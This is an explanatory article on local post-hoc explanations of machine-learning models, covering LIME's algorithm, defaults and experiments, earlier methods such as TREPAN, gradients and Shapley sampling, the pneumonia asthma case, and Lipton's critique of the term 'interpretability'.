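# LIME and other local post-hoc explanations, and Lipton's critique of interpretability

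## Black-box models and the demand for explanations before 2016

A local post-hoc explanation explains why a trained machine-learning model gave the output it did for one particular input, such as a patient or a loan application. A separate procedure produces the explanation after training, usually by changing the input and recording how the output changes. In February 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such procedure, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Four months later, Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability", the property such methods were said to provide, had no agreed meaning.

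People wanted explanations of this sort because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that a user can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see or follow what happens in between. People have wanted to explain such models since at least the neural networks of the 1990s, and most of the components that Ribeiro and colleagues used to build LIME had been published by 2010.

### Classifiers, weights and gradients

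A classifier is a function f that takes a description of a case and returns the probability that the case belongs to some class. The description is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. Each patient has 46 features, including age, temperature and a yes-or-no entry for asthma. Here f(x) is the probability that patient x dies, and training a model means adjusting f until its outputs fit what happened to the patients on record.

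The simplest classifiers start from a linear model:

$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

The weight w_j is the amount g rises when feature j rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. A weighted sum can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, converts the sum to a probability with f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). A sum of −2.2 gives a probability of about 10%, and a sum of 0 gives 50%. Adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds of dying by e, roughly 2.7, for every patient, which raises a probability of 10% to about 23% and a probability of 50% to 73%.

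Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model to numerical targets y₁, …, yₙ, chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error, Σ(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))². With many features, it tends to give every feature some weight, and few people can take in several hundred weights. *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed minimising the same error while keeping the sum of the absolute weights below a fixed bound. Equivalently, one can add a penalty, λΣ|w_j|, to the error. A feature then gets a nonzero weight only if moving its weight away from zero reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty. Some weights are therefore exactly zero, and a heavy penalty makes most of them zero, which leaves a short list of nonzero weights.

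The gradient is the closest equivalent to a set of weights for a nonlinear function. It lists the slopes of f with respect to each feature at a given point. These slopes are the same everywhere in a linear model but vary from point to point in other models. In one of the pneumonia models that Caruana and colleagues trained, the curve for age is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, climbs fast until about 90 and then levels off. Its slope is near zero for a forty-year-old and steep for an eighty-year-old, so no single weight for age would be right for both.

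This is why explanations are divided into global ones, which describe f over all inputs, and local ones, which describe f at or near one input. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, because one vector of coefficients covers every sample, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out. A complex model has no such summary, but its behaviour around a single prediction may still be simple enough to state. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives a toy example in which one class fills a right-angled triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, but along either of the two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate.

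Methods also differ in what they need from the model. Some read its internals, such as the branches of a decision tree or the formula for a gradient. Others only submit inputs and record outputs, which makes them model-agnostic, or applicable to any model. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) argued that querying has a practical advantage because users can keep a familiar form of explanation when a better model of a different type replaces the old one. A common way to use the recorded outputs is to fit a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the original model f rather than to predict the true outcomes.

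### The pneumonia case

The standard example of why explanations matter comes from a mid-1990s project recounted by Caruana and colleagues. Several institutions were comparing machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who lived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

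The researchers had been alarmed by a rule that a less accurate method, which learned explicit if-then rules, had found in the data: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A system that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the hospital care that had kept them alive.

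Test accuracy could not have exposed this. Developers normally measure accuracy on records held back from training, and those records come from the same hospitals with the same habits of treatment. Asthmatics in the held-back records had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a model that rated them low-risk was correct about them, and correcting the pattern would, if anything, have lowered its test score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that learning such patterns improves a model's test score, and that the same model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know how the patient would fare without that care, and the records contain little evidence about that. As Lipton observed, using the model for triage would change the treatment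 and so invalidate the prediction.

The researchers had not looked inside the neural networks, but they inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. The rule learner had picked it up from the data, so the more accurate networks must have done so too. The researchers could have fixed that fault, for instance by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they based their decision on the faults they might not know about. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective because pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the wrong sign for asthma, but the researchers could fix that by changing one visible weight.

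The worry about unknown faults was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's data sets. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It scored an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose votes are combined). It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original study had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract hosted by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, argues that the network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that the researchers did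 not know because the rule learner, which had exposed the asthma problem, happened to produce no rule about them.

Caruana and colleagues concluded from the case that people should use models they can read and edit. Another possible conclusion is to keep the accurate black box and find a way to probe it. Either way, the explanation only shows a pattern, and someone who knows how hospitals treat asthmatics still has to recognise it as dangerous. Caruana and colleagues also warn against interpreting their curves as causal.

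### Earlier ways of questioning a black box

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a global surrogate for a neural network. The surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features that ends in a class, and it imitates the network. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree one question at a time, each time expanding the branch where a better fit would remove the most disagreement with the network. Because few training examples reach the lower branches, TREPAN generates more by drawing random feature values that fit the answers leading to that branch, then labels them with the network's predictions. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

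Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the share of test examples that the TREPAN tree and the network put in the same class. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% for recognising stretches of DNA called promoters to 95.9% for congressional voting records. The trees were also fairly accurate. On heart-disease data, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and an ordinary tree trained directly on the data 71.0%.

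These are good numbers for a tree of at most 15 questions, but the cap limits how closely the tree can match the network. Craven and Shavlik set it to keep the trees readable, and acknowledged that in some domains a faithful tree might have to be very large. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on about one input in seven, and it can't explain the network's output for those inputs. Because TREPAN models the distribution of each feature separately, the cases it generates can also combine values that never occur together. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility problematic to measure, so they counted the trees' nodes and symbols instead, treating fewer as more readable.

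Baehrens and colleagues gave up on describing the whole model and took the gradient at the input as the explanation:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla f(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much. They tried this on the task of predicting whether a chemical compound causes mutations in a standard laboratory test. The data covered 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a probabilistic model on 2,000 compounds and computed a gradient for each of the other 4,512. Nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to cause mutations had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones.

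The gradient was positive for most compounds containing an epoxide, one of the harmful substructures, but just below zero for almost all the steroids that contained one. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. The local explanations recovered this exception, which a global ranking of features would have hidden by averaging over all compounds.

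A gradient describes an infinitely small step, however, which can be uninformative. Baehrens and colleagues give the example of three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours and only horizontal position matters for the classification. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability peaks, so the gradient is zero and does not show that horizontal position matters. The curvature of f can still identify the relevant direction there, but not where f is completely flat.

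Some classifiers return only a class, not a probability. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second model that estimates the probability at a point from the classes the classifier assigns to nearby points, and then took the gradient of that second model. This method only requires querying the classifier, but the second model must approximate it everywhere at once. When Ribeiro and colleagues later tested the method on text classifiers whose important words they knew, it recovered few of those words. They attributed this to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many dimensions. They also doubted that anyone could interpret a gradient with hundreds of significant entries.

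Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed a different weakness, which affected methods that hide one feature at a time. If a model computes the OR of two binary features and both are 1, hiding either one leaves the answer at 1, so these methods assign no importance to either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead credited each feature with its Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. In this example, the expected answer is 3/4 when both values are unknown and every combination is equally likely. Knowing both values raises it to 1, and the two features split the difference equally, receiving 1/8 each.

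An exact calculation takes exponentially long, so they estimated it by sampling. To score feature i for an input x, the procedure does the following many times over:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random second input y.
2. Copy into y the values that x has for every feature that comes before i in the order.
3. Query f twice, once with x's value for feature i and once with y's, and record the difference.

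The average difference is the feature's contribution. The procedure uses only inputs and outputs, does not retrain the model, and works on any classifier, but it is slow. In the worst case, getting 99% of the contributions to within 0.01 of their true values takes about 65,000 samples per feature, although around a thousand often gave a reasonably low error. For one model of heart-rhythm data with 279 features, a single explanation took more than an hour on a laptop of the time. The random inputs are drawn as if all feature values were equally likely and independent, so they can again include cases that could not exist. The paper's evidence that the results help anyone consists of example charts and a remark that oncologists found them very useful.

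The method also produced one number for every feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko conceded that making an explanation comprehensible when it involves a hundred or more features is a separate problem, which they did not solve. Ribeiro and colleagues addressed it by fitting a surrogate model to a black box's outputs, as TREPAN had done, but only around one input, and by using the Lasso to keep the list of features short.

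## LIME in 2016: fitting a simple model around one prediction

To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited LIME, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

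### The algorithm

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive. Many such classifiers work on word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and a reader could not make sense of an explanation in terms of those numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish the features x that the model uses from an interpretable representation x′, a list of ones and zeros that records which human-readable parts are present. Each entry stands for one word in the review, so the review's own x′ is all ones. A perturbation z′ is a copy of that list with some ones changed to zeros.

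The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Choose at random how many words to keep, then choose at random which ones.
2. Turn the resulting list z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, in this case the review without the missing words, and record the output f(z).
3. Give the copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K nonzero weights to the N recorded outputs.

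The first step chooses the number of words before the words themselves, so the copies fall at every distance from the original review, from nearly complete to nearly empty. If each word instead had an even chance of being removed, almost every copy of a 100-word review would lack about half its words.

The weight in the third step comes from an exponential kernel:

$$\Pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

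For the distance D, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy identical to the original has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. The choice of σ therefore determines which inputs count as near the one being explained.

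The general objective balances fit against simplicity:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \Pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

G is the family of simple models that may serve as explanations, and ξ(x) is the member with the lowest total. The loss 𝓛 is the sum of squared errors, each multiplied by its copy's weight. The black box f takes the full input z, while the surrogate g takes only the ones and zeros in z′. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, which for a decision tree could be its depth. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models and set Ω to zero for up to K nonzero weights and to infinity beyond that, which makes the penalty a hard limit. They describe Ω as a measure of complexity, as opposed to interpretability, so the formula does not measure whether a person can understand a list of ten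 weighted words.

Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing a huge number of combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation they call K-Lasso. It starts with a Lasso penalty so heavy that every weight is zero, then relaxes the penalty until K words have nonzero weights. It then drops the penalty and refits the weights of those K words by weighted least squares, because the Lasso shrinks even the weights it keeps.

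A word's weight estimates how much its presence raises or lowers the predicted probability, averaged over the neighbourhood. Only words in the text can receive a weight, so an explanation cannot show that the classifier classified a review as negative because the review lacked the word "excellent".

Most of LIME's running time goes to querying the black box. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took about three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to random sampling because of its kernel. Other researchers later tested this claim.

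### A worked example: "not bad"

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used LIME to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produced the rating.

Suppose a review consists of the words "not bad". The classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.8 with both words, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.5 with neither. There are only four possible copies, so sampling is unnecessary. If D² is the number of deleted words, LIME's kernel gives the full text weight 1, each copy with one deletion weight a = e^(−1/σ²), and the empty text weight a². The value of a is close to 1 for a wide kernel and close to 0 for a narrow one.

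The surrogate is g = w₀ + w₁·(not) + w₂·(bad), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With these kernel weights, the least-squares weight for a word works out as an average of the effect of adding it in two situations. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.7 if "bad" is there (from 0.1 to 0.8) and lowers it by 0.1 if "bad" is missing (from 0.5 to 0.4). The first situation counts for 1/(1+a) of the average and the second for a/(1+a), which gives

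$$w_{\text{not}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.1a}{1+a} = 0.7 - \frac{0.8a}{1+a}$$

Adding "bad" raises the probability by 0.4 if "not" is there and lowers it by 0.4 if it is missing, so

$$w_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.4 - 0.4a}{1+a} = 0.4 - \frac{0.8a}{1+a}$$

The table gives the results for three neighbourhoods. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

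| a | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" | Surrogate's output for the full text (true value 0.8) | Surrogate's output for the empty text (true value 0.5) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.79 | −0.16 | 0.90 |

The classifier, the review and the four probabilities are the same in every row, yet "bad" is irrelevant in the first and accounts for about a third of the total weight in the last. All the rows are calculated correctly, since each is the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood. The first fit treats all four texts equally, while the last mostly describes the effect of single deletions from the full text. The last fit matches the full text closely but gives the empty text a negative probability.

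The two extremes match older ways of scoring features. For a = 1, the weights equal the two words' Shapley values. As a approaches 0, the weights approach 0.7 and 0.4, the drops in probability from deleting only "not" and only "bad", respectively. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that LIME in general turns into this one-at-a-time deletion as the kernel width shrinks, and supports this with experiments rather than a proof.

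No value of a lets the linear model express that "bad" raises the score only when "not" is also present. Someone who reads a weight of 0.33 as a general fact about "bad" would expect "bad film" to score higher than "film". Explanations of real texts also depend on the neighbourhood. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a review in which the word "came" counted against the prediction at one kernel width and in favour of it at a larger one, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width.

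### Text, images and tables

The 2016 paper leaves several choices open, and the software that Ribeiro and colleagues released handles them differently for each kind of data. The software also fits the simple model differently from the paper. According to the LIME package's documentation, it uses ridge regression by default, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. A separate step picks the K features, and the Lasso is one of the options for that step.

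The following table summarises the defaults. The weights in its last two rows follow from the default kernels.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable part | A distinct word | A patch of similar pixels | A feature's value being in the same quarter of the training values as the original |
| Replacement for a missing part | Nothing | The patch's average colour | A value from another quarter |
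| Number of copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of a copy with half its parts missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight of a copy with all its parts missing | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

When LIME deletes a word from a text, it deletes every occurrence. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the altered text's weight then depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. At the default width, a review missing half its distinct words still gets half the weight of the full text, even though it may no longer make sense. A user who cares about word order can instead treat each occurrence as a separate part and replace it with a placeholder.

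An image has no ready-made parts, so LIME first divides it into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. The 2016 paper greys out missing superpixels. The software, as described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), instead fills each one with its own average colour and typically highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. Filling a nearly uniform superpixel with its average colour hardly changes it, so it can receive a weight near zero even when the model relies on it.

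The image version also switches each superpixel off with probability one half, without first choosing how many to remove. Garreau and Mardaoui worked with about 100 superpixels per image. With that many, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 switched off, so practically none of the 1,000 copies closely resemble the original. The kernel can only give more weight to copies with somewhat fewer superpixels missing.

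Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph for which the Inception network's top predictions were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard. They argued that such an explanation increases trust in the network because it shows that the mistake was reasonable. However, an explanation that looks natural to people may not match what the network computes, and the example includes no separate check that this one does.

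The division into superpixels also affects the explanation. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the areas marked as relevant varied strongly between them. The default algorithm, Quick-Shift, agreed least with areas a person had marked as relevant, though such agreement doesn't measure fidelity to the model. The variation between algorithms means that an image explanation partly reflects how the software divided the image.

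Tables require the largest departure from the original idea, because a patient's age cannot simply be absent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the 2016 paper covers text and images, and that the table version came with the software. For a pneumonia patient aged 70, the software divides the ages in the training data into four bins with equal numbers of patients. To make a copy of the patient, it picks one of four bins at random for each feature and draws a value within that bin from a bell curve fitted to the training data. It then checks whether the copy's age falls in the same bin as 70.

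On average, then, a synthetic patient shares only a quarter of its bins with the real one. The default kernel does little to correct this, since it gives 41% of the maximum weight to a synthetic patient that shares no bins with the real one. The software also draws each feature separately, so synthetic patients can have impossible combinations of values, as in TREPAN.

Binning has an advantage in the three-cluster example of Baehrens and colleagues, where the gradient fails at the centre of the middle cluster. A straight line fitted to the horizontal position would also be flat there, because the probability falls equally on both sides. But if a bin roughly covers the middle cluster, leaving it in either direction lowers the probability, so the horizontal position gets a positive weight.

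Other packages handle tables differently. Garreau and von Luxburg mention localModel, which chooses new bins for each case, and iml, which uses no bins. The book chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* discusses a more basic alternative, drawing the copies close to the input instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. Two people who report a "LIME explanation" of the same prediction may therefore have fitted their linear models to quite different data.

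### Submodular pick: a few explanations for the whole model

One explanation gives little reason to trust a model on other inputs, and users don't have time to read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a user will look at B explanations and propose a procedure, submodular pick, to choose them. The procedure aims to cover the features that matter most to the model while avoiding repetition.

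The procedure explains every case in a collection and stores the absolute weights in a matrix W, with one row per case and one column per feature. It then scores the overall importance of feature j as

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|}$$

A word that appears in many explanations scores highly, though the square root limits the advantage of very common words. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of them:

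$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j=1}^{d'} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : |W_{ij}| > 0\big]\, I_j$$

In the paper's toy example with five documents and five words, the procedure first picks a document whose explanation includes the most widespread word. It then skips a document that would add no new words and picks one that does. Together, the two explanations cover four of the five words.

Finding the best set takes too much computation when the collection is large, so the procedure adds one explanation at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that the amount an explanation would add never rises as the set grows. For functions of this kind, the step-by-step method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

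Coverage ignores the sign of a weight. Two explanations would be redundant by this measure if "bad" counted towards a positive rating in one and against it in the other, although a user would learn most from seeing both. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that a flexible model's local explanations can conflict, because the model may use the same feature in different ways depending on the other features. They also left open how to extend the procedure to tables and to images, where a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

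### Experiments with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human subjects, on reviews of books and DVDs. Each of the two collections had 2,000 reviews, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. They used 15,000 copies per explanation, allowed ten words in each, and tuned the other settings by cross-validation, trying different values on held-back parts of the data. The results therefore apply to a tuned version of LIME and not necessarily to the software's fixed defaults.

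To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained two kinds of readable classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, limiting each to at most ten words for any review. They could then see which words each classifier used and count how many LIME recovered. Average recall exceeded 90% for both classifiers on both collections of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

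This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words when there are few of them. It is less informative about the weights, which recall does not measure. Logistic regression is also an easy case for LIME because it passes a weighted sum through a smooth curve, so a linear surrogate has almost the right form. The decision trees are a harder test, but they are still far simpler than the models people need explained.

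The second experiment tested whether a simulated user who saw only the explanation could tell if a single prediction should be trusted. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy, as if they were leaked data or message headers. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. With LIME or the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, the user subtracted the contributions of the untrustworthy words and rejected the classifier's prediction if the surrogate's changed. With the greedy method or randomly chosen words, the user rejected the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy word.

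LIME had the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for all four black-box models on both collections. The comparison with the gradient method is fair because both simulated users followed the same rule. The simulated users of the other two methods followed a cruder rule that made them reject a prediction because of a single unimportant word, so part of LIME's lead over those methods comes from providing weights, regardless of how accurate the weights are.

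In the third experiment, the simulated user had to choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so a model that had learned to rely on these words would do worse there. They then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests, looking for pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least five.

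The simulated user read B explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better model more often than the greedy method did, and submodular pick improved the results further, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. But the simulated user recognised every artificial word immediately, whereas a real user would have to know which features make no sense.

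### Experiments with people

For the human experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a type of nonlinear classifier, to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages came from 20 newsgroups, a standard collection from online discussion groups. The classifier labeled 94.0% of the test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. As in the pneumonia case, the test data had the same accidental pattern, so testing on it could not reveal the problem.

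They collected 819 web pages on each subject to measure how well the classifier would do on other text. They also trained a second classifier on the messages after removing many of the misleading features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone relying on test accuracy would choose the original classifier, which does little better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with up to six words explaining each classifier's prediction. The explanations came from LIME or the greedy method, and the messages were chosen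 at random or by submodular pick, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers in all four groups were good at identifying the cleaned classifier, but they did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random choice.

Every worker saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done with only the messages and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection without noticing the problem, which suggests that raw data would have helped less. The flaw was also easy to show in this format, because a single word such as "Posting" reveals it.

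A further experiment tested whether such workers could repair the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers and retrained again, which produced 50 classifiers. A third round produced 250.

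Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose well above the original level. The three rounds of cleaning took just under 11 minutes per classifier. Workers who saw explanations chosen by submodular pick removed 200 words on average, against 157 with random choice, and ended up with better classifiers. They also largely agreed on what to remove: at least half the workers removed 174 of the 200 words, and all of them removed 68. This is the most practical result in the paper, because it measures an improvement on new data rather than an opinion about the model. Here too, though, the experiment compared only two ways of choosing explanations and had no group working from the messages alone.

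The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

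| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, particularly in the number who named snow. But the same students answered both times, and no control group looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint that something was wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

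The test also included only a bad classifier. Any explanation that made people more suspicious would have lowered trust in it, so the result does not show that LIME helps people tell good classifiers from bad ones. The newsgroup experiment addresses that question more directly because participants had to choose between two models. Controlled studies of whether explanations improve decisions came later, from other researchers.

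### Limits that the authors stated

One of two weaknesses that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged is that the interpretable representation may be unable to express what a model responds to. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint belongs to the whole picture, so which superpixels are present cannot explain the label. By default, the software also fills each switched-off superpixel with its average colour, which in a sepia photograph is still sepia. Even a copy with every superpixel switched off would therefore look retro, and all the weights would be close to zero.

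The other weakness is that a model may be strongly nonlinear even close to the input, so no short linear model fits it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user, or using it to choose between families of explanation, such as linear models and trees. The package reports R² for this purpose. In the "not bad" example, an R² of 0.36 would give a user reason to doubt the explanation for a = 1. The R² of 0.90 for a = 0.1 could mislead a user, because it measures the fit only in the neighbourhood that the kernel defines. The same surrogate gives the empty text an impossible probability of −0.16.

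In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro and colleagues added that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there however well a surrogate imitates it. In *Nothing Else Matters* (November 2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin conceded that even when a linear explanation is faithful near an input, users cannot easily tell which other inputs it covers. They proposed replacing the linear model's weights with anchors, which are if-then rules that state when they apply.

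## Lipton's critique in 2016: one word for several goals

Ribeiro and colleagues required explanations to be "interpretable", and many other papers of the time made similar claims. Lipton asked what the word meant. He had already questioned whether deep neural networks were uninterpretable in any way that logistic regression was not, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 article for the data-science site KDnuggets. He presented the full argument at a workshop in 2016, expanded it in March 2017, and published a revised version in two magazines of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2018. The versions differ in several places, including their discussion of LIME.

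### An undefined term

Lipton observes that papers often claim interpretability without defining it. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined. If there were an unwritten definition, papers would give similar reasons for wanting interpretability and would call similar models interpretable. Instead, he found that the reasons varied and sometimes conflicted. Some authors meant that a person can follow how the model works, while others meant that a separate procedure can give useful information about its outputs. Humans are interpretable only in the second sense, because a doctor can explain a diagnosis but nobody can trace the process in the doctor's brain that produced it.

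This evidence is enough to reject the unwritten definition. However, Lipton supports the rest of his claim with examples and doesn't count how many papers leave the term undefined. At least one paper he cites does define it. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation interpretable if it gives a "qualitative understanding" of how the inputs relate to the output. They add that this depends on the audience, since a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities while a layperson may prefer a short list of weighted features. The definition is loose because it includes no test of whether someone has understood.

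The choice between "agreed" and "ill-defined" also omits a third possibility, that the word has several meanings, each clear enough in its own paper. Lipton moves towards this view when he concludes that interpretability is several distinct ideas. Ambiguity is easier to fix than vagueness because authors only need to state which meaning they intend, whereas a vague meaning must still be made precise.

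### Five reasons for wanting an explanation

Scores such as accuracy and AUC require only the model's predictions and the true answers. Lipton infers that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something those scores leave out. An employer, for example, may want a hiring model to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. If such a function existed, developers could include it in the training objective and would not need an interpretation to check whether the model is ethical. The scores can also leave something out when people use a model in conditions that differ from those in its training data.

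Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar gap. A website's owners can measure how accurately a model recommends articles, but their goal is to keep readers coming back. If an explanation shows that the model relies heavily on signs of "clickbait", the owners may prefer a less accurate model that doesn't.

If this account is right, "interpretability" has so many meanings because people ask for it when they have a goal they cannot measure, and such goals may have little else in common. The account also gives no reason to expect one technique to serve all of these goals, or to assume that an explanation will close the gap between what someone wants and what they can measure.

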